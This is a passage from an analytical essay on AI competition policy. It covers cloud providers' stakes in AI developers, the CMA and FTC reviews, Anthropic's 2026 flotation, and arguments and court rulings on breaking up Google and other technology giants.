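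The coalition's fear that Microsoft would keep OpenAI's models from rival clouds was reasonable in 2024, when the contract allowed it. The deal no longer allows this. No authority ordered the change, though regulators' attention may have helped bring it about.

The revenue OpenAI brings Microsoft now gives it some power over the company. It brought in $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total (Bishop 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). An analysis of Microsoft's filings that summer attributed about 70 percent of its AI revenue to OpenAI (Corden 2026, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*). A supplier can't easily bully a customer of that size. But OpenAI's bargaining power is weaker than these figures suggest, because it has already promised to spend the $250 billion.

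### Mistral, Inflection and the early Anthropic deals

The CMA examined four other partnerships, and its reasons differed from case to case.

| Deal | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No material influence, so no merger to review |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | A merger, which the CMA cleared |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's British business was too small for a review |
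| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence, so no merger to review |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but no later change of control |

The Inflection deal is the best test of the claim that partnerships avoid merger control, because it looked least like a takeover. Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff but did not buy the company. According to the coalition's May submission, Microsoft paid $620 million for a non-exclusive licence and $30 million to prevent legal claims. The coalition quoted a partner at Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, who called this the new way for technology giants to make acquisitions without approval from the FTC, the American competition authority.

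Microsoft's deal with Inflection did not avoid merger review in Britain. The CMA treated the staff and the licence together as a business that Microsoft had acquired, then cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. The European Commission also considered the deal a merger, but dropped the case that September after the EU's highest court limited the Commission's power to review deals below national thresholds. The CMA could therefore review a deal that the Commission could not, which suggests that the gaps lie in particular laws rather than in merger control as such.

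The coalition's forecasts from May 2024 have a mixed record. It doubted that Inflection would matter again, and Inflection has stopped competing with the leading chatbots. It also feared that Microsoft's €15 million investment would tie Mistral to Azure for years and discourage it from releasing its models openly. But Mistral built its own computing capacity and released its large model openly in December 2025. Its largest outside investor is now ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines.

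The coalition predicted that Anthropic would rely almost exclusively on Amazon, which had invested $4 billion in it and become its main cloud provider. Article 19 and the other signatories thought that switching costs or contract terms might stop Anthropic from using other providers. Instead, Anthropic added suppliers, and by late 2026 it had promised more money to Google than to Amazon.

### What the American inquiry found

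The FTC opened its own inquiry in January 2024 into investments in OpenAI and Anthropic by Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet. Fortune (2024) described the initial reaction as "a big shrug". But the FTC could compel the companies to hand over documents, and the staff report it published in January 2025 gives a better picture of the contracts than the coalition could.

The staff found that the cloud companies had received significant stakes in the developers and shares of their revenue, along with some rights to consultation, control over certain decisions or exclusivity. Developers also had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud. For example, if a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer has to spend $3 billion of it on that company's servers, most of the cash comes back as sales, and the investor keeps its shares. Running the servers costs money,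 but the shares still cost the cloud company less than they would cost an investor that doesn't sell cloud services.

The staff warned that such deals could leave other developers short of computing power and engineers, make it harder for the partners to switch, and give the cloud companies sensitive information. They did not find that any of the deals broke the law. Their report confirms much of what the coalition had guessed about the terms but does not establish whether competition suffered.

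### Anthropic's flotation

In its January 2024 submission, published by Article 19, the coalition wrote that independent AI developers could eventually have threatened the largest technology companies, but that this was not happening. Anthropic was one of its two examples. The company went public on 19 November 2026, in what the Associated Press called the largest initial public offering ever, and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading.

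That is hard to reconcile with the idea of a captive start-up. To look for control over OpenAI, the CMA examined voting power and funding, rights over technology, and the supply of computing. The same factors can be checked for Anthropic.

Anthropic's backers have little formal power. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the flotation, describes a class of shares without votes, held mainly by strategic business partners. A company belonging to the founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic chooses a majority of the directors. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the contracts filed with the prospectus also cap Amazon's stake at 12 percent.

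Funding gives the backers more leverage. Rijo also reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. But Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the flotation, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so it could survive losing any one investor. No backer has an exclusive licence like the one Microsoft once had from OpenAI, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude through their clouds.

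Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic has made computing commitments of at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic must pay these backers even if demand falls and it doesn't use the capacity, provided that they deliver it. The total is about six years of Anthropic's revenue at the rate of the second quarter of 2026, though that revenue has been growing very quickly. Anthropic's customers have made no comparable commitment, and many can leave with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

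Anthropic's prospectus warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that help them compete (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The coalition alleged almost exactly this in 2024. But companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that any supplier has done this.

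The backers also profit when Anthropic does well, so they gain less from taking its customers. Suppose Google's Gemini wins a customer who would have brought Anthropic $100 of profit. If Google owned 10 percent of Anthropic, it would lose $10 through its shares, plus whatever it would have earned by selling Anthropic the computing power. Google would still gain from winning the customer, but less than a company with no stake would. Shaxson and Godfrey count cross-holdings like this among the signs of monopoly power. Judging by this example, they seem to weaken competition between investor and developer without ending it, and Google and Anthropic do still compete to make the best models.

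So the flotation refutes the strong form of the prediction. Anthropic has become a serious competitor to its backers in AI models, and they don't control it. But its growth has helped expand Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses rather than threatening them.

Anthropic is trying to depend on them less. It has agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX. Forlini also describes a plan called Anthropic Direct, in which partners will build and run data centres for it, with five-year leases worth $125.2 billion. Neither would make Anthropic fully independent, because SpaceX owns a competing AI developer and Anthropic's largest source of infrastructure finance is Broadcom, which helps Google design its chips.

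## Forced breakups as the remedy

Anthropic rents much of its computing from companies that compete with it. A regulator could respond with a behavioural remedy, such as ordering a cloud provider to give rival developers the same terms as its own AI team. Shaxson and Godfrey usually prefer a structural remedy, splitting the company, and compare rules of conduct to sandcastles facing an incoming tide.

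### The argument for splitting companies

The argument for breakups begins with politics. A company with monopoly power makes unusually large profits and can spend some of them on lobbyists, think tanks and political donations to weaken the laws that limit its power. Companies in strong competition seldom have money to spare for this. Shaxson and Godfrey quote Franklin Roosevelt's 1938 warning that democracy is unsafe if private power grows stronger than the state. Their most extreme example is IG Farben, the chemicals company that supplied Hitler's war machine.

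Shaxson and Godfrey's modern examples are Google and Facebook, which take advertising money that used to pay for local news and, the two authors argue, promote inflammatory content because it holds people's attention. They expect AI to "supercharge" surveillance advertising, which targets people using data about their behaviour, and they call the danger to democracy existential. They don't explain how AI would make it worse, but a model could plausibly write a different political message for each voter, using what a platform knows about that person. A breakup would prevent this only if it separated the data from the advertising, and even then advertisers could buy similar data from brokers. Shaxson and Godfrey are concerned with who owns AI and decides what it is for, and they don't discuss the danger that people might lose control of AI systems.

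They argue that rules of conduct fail against companies this large. They quote Olivier Guersent, then the European Commission's top competition official, who called behavioural remedies "usually ineffective" because the company always knows more than the regulator and monitoring it takes so many staff. Fines are also small relative to these companies' profits. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising technology in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026). At its 2024 rate of profit, Google's parent company would earn that in less than two weeks.

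Breaking up a company removes its reason to misbehave. Google runs the main advertising exchange and also acts for buyers and sellers, an arrangement one of its executives compared to Goldman Sachs owning the New York Stock Exchange. An independent owner of the exchange would gain nothing by favouring Google's tools, so nobody would need to search its code for favouritism. Shaxson and Godfrey add that smaller companies are easier to regulate. A fine can threaten their survival, and a government can let one go bankrupt because others will take over its work, whereas no government would dare to shut down Google Search.

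The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that splitting a company reduces its political power. Two halves with the same interests can fund the same lobbyists. A split reduces that power more when the resulting companies have conflicting interests. After the breakup of the American telephone company AT&T, the local and long-distance companies lobbied against each other for years over entry into each other's markets.

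### When and how they would do it

Shaxson and Godfrey would break up only some large companies, and would first ask how each one grew. They see companies that grew by buying others as good candidates, and those that grew through useful innovation as poor ones. They would be wary of splitting natural monopolies such as railways, and describe the division of Britain's rail system as a mess. The harm must also come from market power, so breaking up a carmaker because it fits faulty parts won't help.

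These tests rule out more of the AI stack than Shaxson's general argument suggests. Amazon built its cloud business itself, and Nvidia became dominant mostly by designing better chips and software. Google's advertising business fits the tests much better, because Google built it partly through takeovers.

The simplest kind of breakup reverses a recent merger. Shaxson and Godfrey give the example of the CMA's 2021 order that Facebook sell Giphy, a library of animated images, and say the order caused little fuss. But Facebook's owner, Meta, appealed and didn't sell until 2023, when it received $53 million for a company it had bought for $315 million.

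Shaxson and Godfrey also suggest removing a single harmful unit, or separating businesses whose interests conflict. YouTube, for example, could keep hosting videos while users chose another company to recommend them. Where possible, they prefer laws that ban a whole type of combination to court cases against one company at a time. Their model is the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banking from investment banking in the United States.

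### The historical examples

Their four main historical examples are real successes in some respects, but several of the details are wrong.

| Company | Shaxson and Godfrey's account | Correction or detail |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | Became 33 companies in 1911, including Texaco | The parent gave up 33 subsidiaries, which left 34 companies. Texaco was an independent rival |
| IG Farben | Broken up in 1956 | The Allies ordered the split in 1950, and the main successors existed by early 1952 |
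| AT&T | Broken up in 1982, or in 1984 | AT&T agreed to the split in January 1982 and carried it out on 1 January 1984 |
| British Airports Authority (BAA) | Controlled 90 percent of UK runway capacity until its breakup in 2009 | BAA handled just over 60 percent of UK passengers, and about 90 percent in south-east England. The order came in 2009 and the last sale in 2013 |

Standard Oil's breakup did less for competition at first than Shaxson and Godfrey imply. The company's share of American refining had already fallen from about 90 percent to roughly two-thirds before the breakup. Each shareholder received shares in all the new companies, so John D. Rockefeller and other investors owned firms that were supposed to compete. If a court split Google in the same way, the same investors would at first own both halves.

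The breakup of IG Farben provides better evidence about innovation. The economist Felix Poege, whose paper Shaxson and Godfrey cite, found that patenting rose strongly in the technologies where the breakup had reduced concentration. But occupying armies imposed the breakup, and no competition authority has comparable power.

AT&T is the most useful comparison for technology companies, because engineers had to divide a single working network, which they did in two years. However, AT&T had agreed to the split, and a federal judge, Harold Greene, then spent twelve years supervising it and deciding which businesses the new local companies could enter. AT&T's case therefore required both a breakup and policing, although Shaxson and Godfrey say that breaking up a giant takes less time and bureaucracy than policing one.

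BAA was easier to divide because its airports already had separate sites, runways and staff. The CMA later estimated that the sales would bring passengers and airlines £870 million of benefits by 2020.

Shaxson and Godfrey's history leaves out the closest precedent for today's cases, the failed attempt to break up Microsoft. In June 2000 an American judge ordered the company to separate Windows from its other software. An appeals court overturned the order a year later, and the government settled for rules on Microsoft's conduct.

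### An illustration: Google's cloud and its AI models

Shaxson and Godfrey recommend separating the storage of data from its analysis, including analysis by AI. This is the closest Shaxson has come to proposing that a cloud business be split from an AI model business. Google is a good example of a company that such a split would affect, because it has both a large cloud business and one of the leading models.

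One new company would take the data centres, the TPU chips and the cloud customers. The other would take the Gemini models, the researchers who build them and the Gemini app. The cloud company would also have to sell Google's shares in Anthropic, or it would still have a reason to favour one developer.

The split would end the conflict of interest that Anthropic warned its investors about. Google supplies chips to Anthropic, a competitor, so when chips are scarce it has to choose between Anthropic and its own researchers. An independent cloud company wouldn't face that choice because it would have no AI model of its own.

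After a split, the model company would probably pay more for computing. Suppose an hour on a chip costs Google $1.20 and outside customers pay $2. Google's researchers can now use the chip at cost, but as a separate company they might have to pay $2 and run fewer experiments. This would be a real loss if chips were idle. If every chip is in demand, the loss is much smaller, because Google already gives up $2 from a customer for each hour it uses a chip itself.

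Google could also lose some of the benefit of designing chips and models together. This seems manageable, since Anthropic works with Amazon to design Trainium chips without belonging to Amazon. Losing the income from search advertising, which helps pay for Gemini, might matter more.

After the split, Google's two halves would have roughly the relationship that Amazon and Anthropic have now. Customers would still face the same three large cloud providers, and leaving one would be just as hard. The new cloud company could also sign an exclusive deal with one developer unless a regulator prevented it. So the split would stop Google favouring its own models, but it wouldn't make the cloud market less concentrated, and some rules of conduct would still be necessary.

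### Objections

Critics say breakups sacrifice economies of scale. Shaxson and Godfrey accept this for a few industries, such as aircraft manufacturing, but say such economies are especially hard to find in big technology firms. They again rely on Tommaso Valletti's claim about very large firms in general. That claim is weak evidence about AI, where a company can spread the cost of training one model over hundreds of millions of users.

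Leading models are expensive to build, which is a serious objection to splitting a developer in two, because each half would have fewer chips and researchers. The objection is weaker when a developer is separated from a cloud company, because the research team stays together. Anthropic has shown that a separate developer can raise very large sums, although much of its early money came from Amazon and Google.

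Others fear that breakups would help China. Shaxson and Godfrey answer that this is "exactly back to front", because protected giants become complacent and weaken the economy they are supposed to defend. They cite Boeing as a national champion that went wrong, but elsewhere they use it as their example of a company that needs to be large, and blame some of its troubles on selling off core divisions. Their answer also leaves out timing. Even a breakup that strengthened American AI in the long run could distract a leading developer for two or three years, and the best Chinese models are only months behind.

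The most difficult objection to breaking up AI companies is that more competitors might race harder and take less care. If each developer independently has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 3 percent with three developers (1 − 0.99³) and nearly 6 percent with six. Competition could also raise each developer's risk if developers cut safety tests short to release a model first.

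Shaxson and Godfrey don't discuss an AI race, but they accept that competition can be harmful. They want strong rules to accompany any breakup because companies can win customers by polluting more or using child labour. Balanced Economy Project's *Can breaking up big tech firms tackle disinformation and hate speech?* compares the common fear that breakups multiply the problem to the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse chops up a runaway magic broom and then faces many more. The group replies that breakups and regulation are "not an either/or proposition" and that a good breakup makes regulation easier. One reason, according to Shaxson and Godfrey, is that fines hurt companies more when competition keeps their profits low.

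That works for harms a regulator can notice and punish before they spread. A fine can't undo a catastrophe, so rules to prevent one have to apply before a company trains or releases a dangerous model. Low profits may also leave less money for safety research. On the other hand, the leading developers are already racing, and moving Gemini into a separate company would not add another developer. But if the new cloud company supplied newcomers more willingly, as supporters of a breakup would hope, the number of developers would grow, which is a drawback for anyone who worries about racing.

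### What happened to the cases of 2024

Shaxson and Godfrey wrote in 2024 that regulators were finally changing course, though not fast enough. They thought a breakup of Google's advertising business could be among the most beneficial in history. American courts have since rejected every breakup of a technology giant that the government has sought. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* puts the agencies' record at 0–3.

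The first refusal came in September 2025, when Judge Amit Mehta declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser in the search case. He also let Google keep paying for default placement, which earned Apple alone an estimated $20 billion in 2022. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, says Mehta worried about harming Apple and other partners and thought AI competition was making Google's monopoly less secure. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government.

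In November 2025, Meta won outright against the FTC, which wanted to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The judge found that Meta did not have a monopoly at the time of the ruling because it competed with TikTok and YouTube. Meta says friends' posts now make up less than 15 percent of Facebook's feed and 5 percent of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). The FTC was still asking an appeals court to revive the case in October 2026. It had sued in 2020, eight years after Meta bought Instagram, and the market changed while it waited. An AI case could easily face the same problem.

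The advertising case was the strongest test, because Judge Leonie Brinkema had already found that Google illegally tied its exchange, AdX, to the tool publishers use to sell advertising space. The government asked her to order the sale of AdX, with a possible sale of the publishers' tool later. She refused on 2 September 2026. TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* quotes her conclusion that a sale was "neither realistic nor needed".

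*A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) sets out the judge's reasons. Brinkema thought a sale would be too complex, noted that the government had no committed buyer, and expected rules on sharing data and connecting with rivals to achieve the same result. She also thought AI might disrupt this kind of advertising. Montoya, who co-wrote the Open Markets Institute report on which much of Shaxson and Godfrey's case on AI is based, strongly disagrees with the ruling. The reasoning is awkward for Shaxson because both Google judges treated AI as a threat to Google's power, while he and his allies expect Google to use AI to extend it.

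These rulings also undermine Shaxson and Godfrey's claim that proof of monopolisation is enough to trigger structural remedies under American law. The government proved monopolisation in both Google cases but got no breakup in either. Their argument about democracy doesn't help much in such a case either, because the judge has to decide how to restore competition in a particular market. Legislation therefore looks like the better route for them, though it would need political support that they have yet to win.

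The results don't show that behavioural remedies work. Brinkema's rules require Google to let rival exchanges connect to its publishers' tool on the same terms as AdX, but they last only six years. ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) reports that government lawyers had warned that Google could manipulate its algorithms in ways "too difficult to detect". A Swedish court ruling from July 2026 is good evidence for this concern. The court found that changes Google made to its shopping service in 2017, after a European Commission ruling, had never ended the abuse.

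But Brinkema suggested that behavioural remedies would help more quickly than a breakup delayed by years of appeals, according to AdExchanger. Google told the court that the government's lead economist had accepted that well-designed and properly enforced rules would make a sale unnecessary. The main disagreement is over whether anyone can enforce such rules, and the early signs from the search case are mixed. In Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*, Google accuses the government of demanding more than Mehta's order requires.

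The European Commission could still order a breakup. When it fined Google in September 2025, it told the company to end its conflicts of interest in advertising and concluded that behavioural remedies would not be enough. That November, Google refused to sell anything and offered to change its products instead. The Commission was testing that offer with other companies in January 2026 and had not forced a sale by early September. European law allows a forced sale only if no behavioural remedy would be equally effective, or if an equally effective one would burden the company more.

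The American cases aren't over either. According to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026), the government wants the appeals court to stop Google sharing search revenue with Apple and others, while Google wants it to overturn the monopoly finding. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. The Justice Department has not ruled out an appeal in the advertising case, and monopoly trials of Amazon and Apple are still to come.
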